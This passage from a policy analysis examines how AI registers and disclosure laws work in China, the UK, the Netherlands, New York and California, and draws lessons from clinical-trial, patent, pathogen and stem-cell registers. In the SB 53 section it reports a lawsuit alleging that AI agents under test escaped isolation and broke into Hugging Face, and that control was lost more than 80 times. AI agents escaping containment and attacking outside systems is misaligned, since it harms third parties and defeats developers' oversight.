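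The growth in registrations may reflect a change in developers' behaviour. In January and February 2026, 46 apps registered and 48 services filed. By September and October there were 224 registrations and only 133 filings. Developers may be choosing a listed model to avoid the longer review, in which case the register would be steering them towards products the government has already approved. But renting a model is much cheaper than training one, and developers also rent models in countries without a filing rule. Someone would have to ask developers why they chose a listed model to separate the two explanations.

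App distributors have also acted on the Chinese rules. TechCrunch reported in August 2023 that Apple had removed a number of generative AI apps from its Chinese app store two weeks before the new rules took effect, and had told a developer that such apps needed a permit. The American registration proposals of 2023 and 2024 relied on customers to make checks like this. One large app store seems able to make them with less work than thousands of customers.

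### Registers of government systems

The UK and the Netherlands publish registers of the algorithms their public bodies use. These registers are a useful test of compliance because public bodies have little commercial reason for secrecy, and auditors can ask them which algorithms they use.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which a public body describes a tool, its purpose and how staff use it. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The Guardian found that November that no department had registered a use of AI since the standard became mandatory. After a round of new entries in December, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025. In a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023, 32 of the 87 public bodies that answered said they had already deployed AI. The standard covers only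 tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them, so some of those bodies' tools would not have needed a record, and the survey cannot be used to work out how many records were overdue.

The Netherlands has a better measurement of coverage. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 organisations to list their AI systems. They reported 433, of which only 5% were in the public algorithm register, which was still voluntary. At 5% coverage, searching the register was nearly useless. In the earlier example, where one thing in five is controlled, an empty search would lower the chance that a thing is controlled from 20% to 19.2%, even if searchers recognised every listed system.

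Both counts are old and the registers have grown since, but the counts show that an official register can be nearly empty even when no one is trying to evade it.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required private companies that screen job applicants with automated tools to commission an independent audit for racial and gender bias and post a summary on their websites. As with the state laws on frontier AI, the information is spread across company websites, and no authority keeps a central list.

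For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these pages. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. With a central list, one person could have done this search in much less time.

The 95% of employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. If only 18 of the 391 employers had such a tool, compliance was 100%, and if half did, it was about 9%. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or had no duty under it.

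Officials with legal powers did not do much better. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. A low number of known violations may therefore mostly reflect how thoroughly anyone has checked.

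### California's first year

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required frameworks and transparency reports since January 2026. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. *Position* (2026), a paper on whether tests of a model's behaviour can verify safety claims, already lists a framework by that name in its references, so outside researchers do use these documents.

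Official figures for the first year do not exist yet. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's annual reports on safety incidents and on whistleblowers start in January 2027, and the incident figures will be anonymised and aggregated. Large developers' quarterly summaries to the state of risk from internal use are confidential. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the state had not released its official reporting system early in the year, so companies had to use contact details on a website.

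Neither annual report has to include a count of redactions, so the state's publications may never show how much developers black out. An outside researcher could count the redactions in each document, but that count would miss anything a company left out of its summaries.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, appeared ten months after the duties began. It treats some basic questions as open, including which companies such rules should cover, how detailed the companies' frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Several contributors have since taken jobs with interested parties. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI, and one of the writers has joined the California office that receives the incident reports. They have inside knowledge of the subject but are not disinterested judges of how well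 the law works.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) found little guidance on the specific information developers should disclose about models they use only internally, and proposed a list covering capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Without a common list, two honest companies can publish very different documents, and a reader may mistake the shorter one for evasion.

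#### Alleged breaches

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, Fortune reported that month. OpenAI had treated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as high-risk for cyberattack. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods. The dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's own framework, but nobody could have made the accusation if the framework had not been published. This is probably the best example so far of the law giving outsiders something to check.

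Frameworks can also change after publication. *Silent Revision* (2026) looks for changes that developers did not disclose.

The most serious case against a frontier developer so far began with a victim's report. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model hub. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, then served a subpoena, and sued OpenAI on 16 November. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents.

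The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. He also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes without the total number of test runs, so it doesn't show how often OpenAI lost control.

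OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson said that every major laboratory faces the same challenge and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta considers OpenAI's answers inadequate. The complaint describes them as mostly public material, plus redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his office's view that the known attacks may be only a small part of the problem. No court has ruled on these allegations.

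If the figure of 80 is right, the public learned it from a lawsuit more than ten months after the transparency duties began. OpenAI may have had no duty to report most of those episodes, since loss of control is generally a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the law broadened to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for attempts to get past another company's security. The company opposed an earlier, stricter California bill in 2024.

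Critics had predicted this kind of gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that the law mainly leads developers to disclose their intentions. Supporters can answer that the law was meant to produce evidence for later rules, and that one year is a short trial.

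### How much companies disclose without being made to

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides a baseline for judging whether SB 53 made developers more open. A group led by Stanford researchers compiles the index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose the compute used for training. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

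The index changed its indicators and the companies it covers between editions, so part of the fall comes from a harder test. The range is more informative than the average, because all of these companies faced roughly the same legal duties in 2025, yet one disclosed nearly seven times as much as two others. Commercial strategy apparently mattered more than regulation. The index also found that companies were especially secretive about training data and training compute. California's transparency reports do not have to include either, so a future edition could show no improvement on them even if every developer obeyed the law.

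More disclosure would not necessarily let outsiders check a company's claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. It calls for independent auditors with access to confidential material. Many of the paper's researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit from this proposal. But the Hugging Face case supports their point, because readers of a system card could not have known how well OpenAI's test environment was isolated.

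### Have developers changed what they train or release?

A company could avoid a register by keeping a model just under the compute threshold, staying out of a country, or withholding a product.

Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether developers were keeping training runs just below 10^26 operations to avoid registration. If many did, a graph of training runs would show a cluster just below that threshold and a gap just above it. But only a few dozen models are anywhere near that size, and most of the compute figures are outsiders' estimates that can be wrong by a factor of two or more, so a real cluster would be hard to distinguish. A single model below the threshold isn't evidence of avoidance either, because companies have other reasons to use less compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5,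 and attributed this to better returns from a later stage of training. The penalties also give large companies little reason to avoid registration. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would not weaken its model to avoid filing a form and publishing a web page.

The evidence that companies withhold products from a jurisdiction is clearer. Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024 but did not license the image-reading versions to individuals living in the EU or companies based there. Meta had blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and press reports at the time traced its concern mainly to data-protection law. This case did not involve a register, but it shows that a developer can exclude a region from an open-weight release by changing a few lines of the licence, even though it cannot stop people there from downloading a copy.

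In July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that the two Chinese companies were withdrawing these agents. China's rules on services that imitate human companionship took effect on 15 July. For September and October together, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced one newly filed service of this kind. A low count could mean that companies left the market, that their applications were still waiting, or that few of them had such a product. The withdrawals make the first explanation more plausible, but the rules contain many duties besides filing, and the companies may have been avoiding those.

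China's filing requirement has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing model weights. DeepSeek completed the filing for its public service and still lets anyone download its models. It can do both because the requirement applies to services offered to the public in China, not to a developer abroad who runs the weights on a private machine. A register that held DeepSeek responsible for every copy might have had a different effect.

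### Does registration separate careful developers from evasive ones?

Hadfield and colleagues argued in 2023 that anyone who failed to meet a light registration requirement would deserve a closer look. The value of that advice depends mostly on how many honest parties also fail to comply.

Suppose 1,000 developers must register and 20 of them deliberately do not, to evade the law. If 5% of the other 980 forget or misjudge the threshold, 49 honest developers are also missing. Of the 69 missing developers, 20, or 29%, are evasive, and investigators could reasonably check them all. If half of the honest developers fail to register, 510 developers are missing and fewer than 4% of them are evasive. The Dutch audit found a far higher rate of non-registration than that among public bodies. An investigator who treated every unlisted system there as suspicious would have spent nearly all their time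 on ordinary government offices that had not filled in a voluntary form.

A developer may also stay off a register for financial reasons, without any harmful purpose. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a company may rationally break a disclosure rule if complying would expose it to a larger copyright or privacy claim. In California, hiding the sources of training data can cost up to $2,500 per violation under the unfair competition law, while a single successful copyright suit could cost millions. Such a company is evasive, but finding it would do little to help an official identify people who build weapons.

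A company's absence from a register is most informative when the register covers a small group of large companies. Perhaps a dozen or two will have to register in New York, and an official can telephone each of them, so almost no honest company would be missing by accident. But a developer with $500 million in revenue is hard to overlook even without a register.

Being on a register is also weak evidence that a developer is careful. OpenAI publishes its safety framework and system cards, and it would be near the top of any register of frontier developers. If Bonta's allegations are true, it was careless despite being so visible. A register would not have cleared it even if the allegations are false.

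New York could produce better evidence at little cost. Whenever DIGIT finds a company that should have registered but did not, it could record whether the company misread the threshold, disputed the law, missed the deadline, or tried to hide, and publish the totals each year.

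## What registers in other fields did to behaviour

No AI register has run long enough for researchers to compare developers subject to it with similar developers who were not. Researchers have made such comparisons for clinical trials, patent applications, dangerous pathogens and human embryonic stem cells. The rules on trials and patents required people to disclose information, while those on pathogens and stem cells made access or funding depend on a list.

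Many things can change in the year a register starts, so a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Suppose the number of papers on a listed pathogen falls by 30% after a law takes effect, while papers on an unlisted one fall by 10%. The listed field keeps 70% of its output and the unlisted field keeps 90%. Since 0.7/0.9 is about 0.78, the law may account for a fall of about 22%. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It works only if the two fields would have changed at the same rate without the law.

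### Declaring a trial's goal in advance

A clinical trial measures many outcomes, such as blood pressure, heart attacks and deaths. Investigators judge whether the treatment works by its effect on one of these, the primary outcome. If they can choose it after seeing the data, even a useless drug has a good chance of looking effective. With 20 independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring the drug, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. Outcomes in real trials are correlated, so the true figure is smaller.

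ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of trials, opened in 2000 under a 1997 law that covered treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. Investigators have to enter their primary and secondary outcomes, so anyone can later compare the published paper with the plan.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government research agency. Each tested drugs or dietary supplements against cardiovascular disease in adults and had direct costs of more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. If the underlying success rate had not changed, a difference this large would arise by chance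 about once in 2,000 times. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than their declared primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) would have counted as successes, close to the rate before 2000. The range depends on whether the 12 include the two trials that succeeded on their declared outcome.

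Kaplan and Irvin also tested other explanations. The share of trials using a placebo barely changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so the trend is unlikely to come from later trials comparing new drugs with effective existing ones, which are harder to beat. Drug companies supported 23 of the 25 later trials, and their influence should have produced more favourable results. Unpublished failures are also unlikely to explain the trend, because nearly all trials of this size are published.

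Kaplan and Irvin explicitly decline to say that registration caused the fall. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help. The institute had also become directly involved in designing and running nearly 80% of the trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

Their data give further reasons for caution. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so they had no unregistered trials from the same years for comparison. In their table, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, before the register existed. Registration may have stopped those investigators from switching outcomes at the end, but it cannot have affected how they first designed the trials.

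Deaths from any cause are harder to pick as an outcome after seeing the results, because most large trials report them. Five of the 24 early trials that reported deaths found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the later 25. These numbers are too small to establish a decline, but the choice of outcome would not easily explain one.

Very large trials in general also often fail to show a significant benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 of them, and only 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Compared with that rate, the early NHLBI trials did surprisingly well and the later ones surprisingly badly.

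Registration probably made it harder for investigators to choose their best result afterwards, even if it accounts for only part of the fall. An AI register could get a similar commitment from developers by having them file their list of safety tests, and the scores that would count as dangerous, before running the tests. The frameworks required in New York and California partly do this, but a developer can still decide which test results to put in its summary.

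#### Missing results

US law also requires sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results in the register, normally within a year of finishing data collection on the primary outcome. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, the government's power to fine them dates from a 2016 rule. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose sponsors were legally required to report results. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of the trials, and had done so on time for 41%.

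Reporting is often worse for trials without that duty. In July 2024 the register held more than 500,000 studies, most of them outside the legal requirements, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials without results in October 2020, about 90% of those it examined. It counted only four of them as subject to the American duty, but the real number is probably higher because a court ruling that year extended the duty to older trials.

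Results missing from a register may have been published elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had results in the register, but investigators had reported results for 81% somewhere, usually in a journal, within five years. They had registered 64% of the trials in advance.

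Researchers could count these gaps because sponsors create a trial's entry before it has any results, so a program can easily find entries with a completion date two years ago and an empty results field. The students who searched for New York City's hiring audits had no such register. Frontier AI laws have the same problem, because a developer files or posts its report at release and outsiders have no earlier entry to check it against.

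### Publishing patent applications earlier

Before late 2000, the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted a patent, which took about three and a half years on average. It never published rejected or withdrawn applications. Under the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, the office now publishes applications filed on or after 29 November 2000 18 months after filing, though applicants can opt out if they do not seek protection abroad. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose early publication, arguing that it would hurt inventors and reduce the flow of new inventions.

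In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) tested the effect using 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003. Each had a "twin", an application for the same invention at the European Patent Office, which had published applications at 18 months since 1977. The twins describe equally good inventions, but the new law changed only the US application's publication date. The average change was about two years in the working paper and about a year and a half in the journal version (Hegde and colleagues, 2023).

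After the change, American patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over the ten years following disclosure, and the delay before the first few citations fell by 25% to 29%. Distantly related inventions became more alike, while nearly identical ones became less alike. Applicants abandoned fewer applications. Hegde and colleagues conclude that inventors built on each other's work more and duplicated it less.

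The same Act changed the rules for re-examining patents, gave the patent office more control over its budget and compensated applicants for official delays. Hegde and colleagues think these changes were too small to matter, since re-examination affects less than 0.5% of applications a year. Their results are a better argument that earlier publication was the cause. Citations rose most in fields where patents had previously waited longest to be published, while companies' citations to their own patents, which they could read all along, did not rise significantly.

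The design also assumes that many American inventors had not already seen the European twin, since those who had would have learned nothing new from the American one. The effect was larger for patents with a Japanese twin, published in Japanese, and smallest for international applications, which one central office publishes and passes on to national offices. A document can therefore be public and still reach few of the people who could use it. This counts against leaving AI disclosures scattered across developers' websites.

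A citation shows that an inventor, lawyer or examiner found an earlier patent, but it does not prove that anyone learned from it. The study also measures how technical knowledge spreads rather than whether people become aware of legal limits.

Hegde and colleagues did not find that disclosure discouraged invention, as opponents had feared it would. Companies whose patents gained about 16 extra months of early publication, one standard deviation in the study's measure, raised research spending by 4%. This result probably does not carry over to AI registers that publish training methods, because developers who register a model get nothing comparable to what patent applicants get for disclosure. A patent applicant gives up a secret in return for a possible monopoly, and the 1999 Act added a right to royalties for some copying between publication and grant.

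### Registering laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

The US list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, goes back to a 1996 law that mainly controlled transfers between laboratories. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* describes how Congress tightened the rules after someone sent anthrax spores through the post in autumn 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act restricted who could have access to the agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 required everyone who possessed a listed agent to notify the government, according to the University of South Florida's *Biosafety Program* page.

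Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and is not on the list. They also separated out research that required live, virulent microbes, because the rules on possession apply most directly to it.

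In the two listed fields, researchers published more papers each year, new authors arrived faster, and more organisations worked together. The work did not become concentrated in a few powerful institutions, although some people had expected it to. But turnover among authors also rose, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*.

The largest change was in cost. *Pathogen Security* reports that the number of papers per million dollars of US research funding fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax, from 14 to 6 for Ebola, and from 26 to 17 for *Klebsiella*, an unlisted bacterium. The cost per paper therefore rose 5.7-fold for anthrax, 2.3-fold for Ebola and 1.5-fold for *Klebsiella*. Relative to *Klebsiella*, it rose 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

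Even these adjusted figures overstate the effect of the rules. The government greatly increased spending on biodefence after the anthrax letters, while *Klebsiella* research had no comparable increase. Papers appear some time after the work is funded, and some of the money goes into buildings or classified work that may never produce any. A field that suddenly received several times its usual budget would probably publish fewer papers per dollar even without new rules.

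Scientists' accounts make it likely that the rules caused part of the increase. In Grant, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, reports that some researchers said paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that others had moved research money into cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, said it took her about a month to get clearance for the highest-security laboratory in 1998, but that by 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to start training in a lower-security one. These people had an interest in lighter rules, but the waiting times are specific enough for an official to check.

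Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited foreign collaboration, but Dias and colleagues found that joint papers with foreign scientists increased for Ebola. They decreased only for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The possession rules cannot have caused that decrease directly, since those researchers did not hold the regulated material. The researchers may have avoided the whole subject out of caution, or foreign partners may have left for unrelated reasons.

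#### Can a gene sequence define a listed pathogen?

The register of laboratories depends on a list of named microbes, but laboratories can now order DNA by post and assemble some viruses from it. Such orders give the supplier a DNA sequence but no species name. Variants also arise in nature and in laboratories, so officials have to decide how much a microbe can change before its listed name no longer applies.

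A government advisory board therefore asked whether officials could replace the names with a system that predicts danger from a genetic sequence. *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), a report by the National Research Council of the US National Academies, concluded that they could not, then or in the foreseeable future. The reasons were partly scientific. Whether a microbe causes disease depends on its host and surroundings as well as its genes, and one species can include both harmful and harmless strains. No single feature separates pathogens from everything else. According to the report, only experience with an agent reliably indicates how dangerous it is.

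The other reason was legal. Officials created the category "select agent", and some of the grounds for listing an organism are not biological, so they cannot be inferred from its sequence.

The committee thought an easier task was feasible, deciding whether a new sequence belongs with a known listed organism. It divided this task into two measurements. Content is how many of the organism's parts must be present for a fragment to count as the whole organism, and distance is how closely each part must resemble the original. Officials could list each agent's parts, set a permitted distance for each part and test the system on known genomes, including those of harmless relatives.

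The committee still did not recommend the system, because it had not weighed the costs. It did recommend defining what each name covers clearly enough for a DNA company to tell whether a given sequence falls under it. It also outlined a separate "yellow flag" database, without legal force, for sequences that are not select agents but could help someone make one.

Matching a model to its base is like the easier task. Tests of weights and answers can often show that a fine-tuned model descends from a listed one, but a register would have to set how far the model can differ from the listed one and still be covered. Developers also often distribute a fine-tune as a small file of changes that does nothing until a user combines it with the base model, and the combined model could be dangerous. A register that lists only complete models would not cover such files, much as the pathogen list does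 not cover the shorter pieces of DNA that *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes as a gap in the present rules.

The danger of an AI model is somewhat easier to predict than that of an engineered virus. A tester can run a model on thousands of tasks on an isolated computer, while nobody can ethically infect people to see whether a virus spreads. The results still depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tasks and tools, and no one can determine a model's abilities from its weights with the certainty a regulator would need.

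The committee also warned that a program able to predict a dangerous sequence could help someone design one. That warning becomes more pressing as prediction improves, and *Beyond biosecurity by taxonomic lists* argues that the 2010 verdict on prediction is out of date, citing two US research programmes and software that companies already use to screen orders. An automated test that scores models on their ability to carry out cyberattacks could be misused in the same way, since a developer could train a model to raise its score.

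### Listing stem cells that federal money could support

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Scientists first isolated them in 1998. They grow them in "lines", each a population of cells descended from one embryo. Creating a line destroys the embryo, so the research was politically controversial. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on lines that already existed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, kept a public register of the eligible lines.

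The policy applied only to scientists who wanted federal money. Scientists could study unlisted lines with private or state funds, but those who also had a federal grant needed a physically separate laboratory for work on those lines. Only a few states had outright bans.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect through citations. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from a June 2001 NIH report and separately counted the later papers by American scientists and by scientists elsewhere that cited them. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. RNA interference was also a 1998 breakthrough, but the new policy did not affect it.

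In an invented example, American citations to the stem cell papers double while foreign ones quadruple, a ratio of 0.5. American citations to the RNA papers triple while foreign ones quadruple, a ratio of 0.75. Dividing 0.5 by 0.75 gives 0.67, so American stem cell research is a third below the expected level. The foreign comparison controls for worldwide changes in stem cell research, and the RNA comparison controls for general changes in American science, such as the aftermath of 11 September 2001.

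In the real data, American output was 35% to 40% lower than expected. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003 but only 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by the last year the difference was no longer statistically significant. State funding does not explain the recovery, because little of it had arrived when the recovery began.

Scientists at rich universities recovered first. The average shortfall was about 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% at other American institutions, and the leading universities almost caught up after 2003. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers with foreign co-authors fell only in 2001, which suggests that some Americans worked with colleagues in countries where the rules were looser.

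Furman and colleagues tried two other comparison groups. Neighbouring papers in the same journals gave a similar result. Papers on adult and animal stem cells did not, apart from a decline in 2002 and 2003. Furman and colleagues consider this second group unsuitable because scientists who could not use human embryonic cells could switch to adult or animal cells, which would have changed the group that was supposed to stay unaffected.

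The timing is also a reason for doubt. American output was already 51% below the expected level in 2001, although the policy came only in August and a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the presidential election, which the Supreme Court settled in December 2000. But papers published in the first half of 2001 mostly came from projects that had started before that ruling, so either scientists reacted unusually fast or something else contributed to the fall.

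The expected level is also an estimate of how the field would have grown. American funding had not fallen from a higher level, because the previous administration had invited grant applications but never funded any. Bush's policy brought the first federal money for this research, and scientists compared it with what they had hoped to receive.

The register's fixed cutoff date made the listed lines less useful over time. Most of them were contaminated with mouse cells and had little value for therapy, and many scientists thought newer lines were more promising. President Obama lifted the restriction in 2009. A government that allowed only AI models released before a certain date would create a similar problem within months.

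### Disclosure and permission change different things

Under the rules on trials and patents, people could start work first and disclose later. Those who avoided disclosure did so by leaving a trial's results field empty or by not seeking patents abroad. Pathogen researchers had to get clearance before starting, which took time and money whether or not anyone checked their results. Stem cell researchers could avoid the list by finding other funding, but this was much easier at Harvard than at a small state university.

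New York's register works mostly by disclosure, since officials do not assess the models, so the pathogen and stem cell results are poor evidence that it will slow AI research. They are better evidence about the effects of China's full filing, which makes companies wait for approval, and of a rule that lets only approved researchers use a model's cyberattack abilities. Such a rule would probably lead well-funded laboratories to adapt and smaller ones to drop out or look for foreign partners.

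The four fields also differ from AI in ways that affect how far their results apply.

| Register | Stability of the registered thing | Number of obliged parties | Cost of checking an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | High; the plan has a date, and changes are visible | Thousands of sponsors | Low; compare the paper with the plan |
| Patent applications | High; the published text stays available | Hundreds of thousands of applicants | Low to read, high to match with a product |
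| Dangerous pathogens | Low; microbes mutate, and laboratories can alter them | A few hundred laboratories | High; needs inspections or sequencing |
| Stem cell lines | Moderate; cells keep dividing and can become contaminated | Scientists seeking federal money in a small field | Low for a funder, which can ask for the line's name |
| Frontier AI models | High for one set of weights, low for a model family | Perhaps a dozen or two large developers; far more if derivatives count | Low for an exact copy, high for a closed or altered model |

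On stability, AI models are closest to pathogens. A thief could grow a listed microbe from a small sample or copy a model's complete weights without removing the original, so the owner might not notice. The National Academies have noted that the anthrax bacterium also occurs in the environment, so no register of laboratories can account for every source. Openly released weights raise the same problem. A developer's test plan, however, would be as stable as a trial's, because later changes to the model would not alter what the developer had promised to test.

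How hard it is to enforce a register depends on who checks compliance. The NIH funded the research, so it could enforce its list by asking grant applicants which cells they would use. Governments mostly do not fund frontier models. A cloud company or an app store is better placed to refuse service to an unlisted model, but neither can do so when the model runs on private machines.

Because there are few large developers, registration is easy to enforce but its effects are hard to study. Hegde and colleagues could detect a 14.7% change because they had more than 300,000 pairs of patents. If all twenty companies on a list published 15% more about their models, researchers could easily mistake the increase for normal yearly variation. Nearly all unlisted companies would be much smaller, making them a poor comparison. Effects would be easier to detect in derivative models, because there are hundreds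 of thousands of them. Researchers could compare uploads before and after a duty to name the base model took effect, using a hub without that duty as the control.
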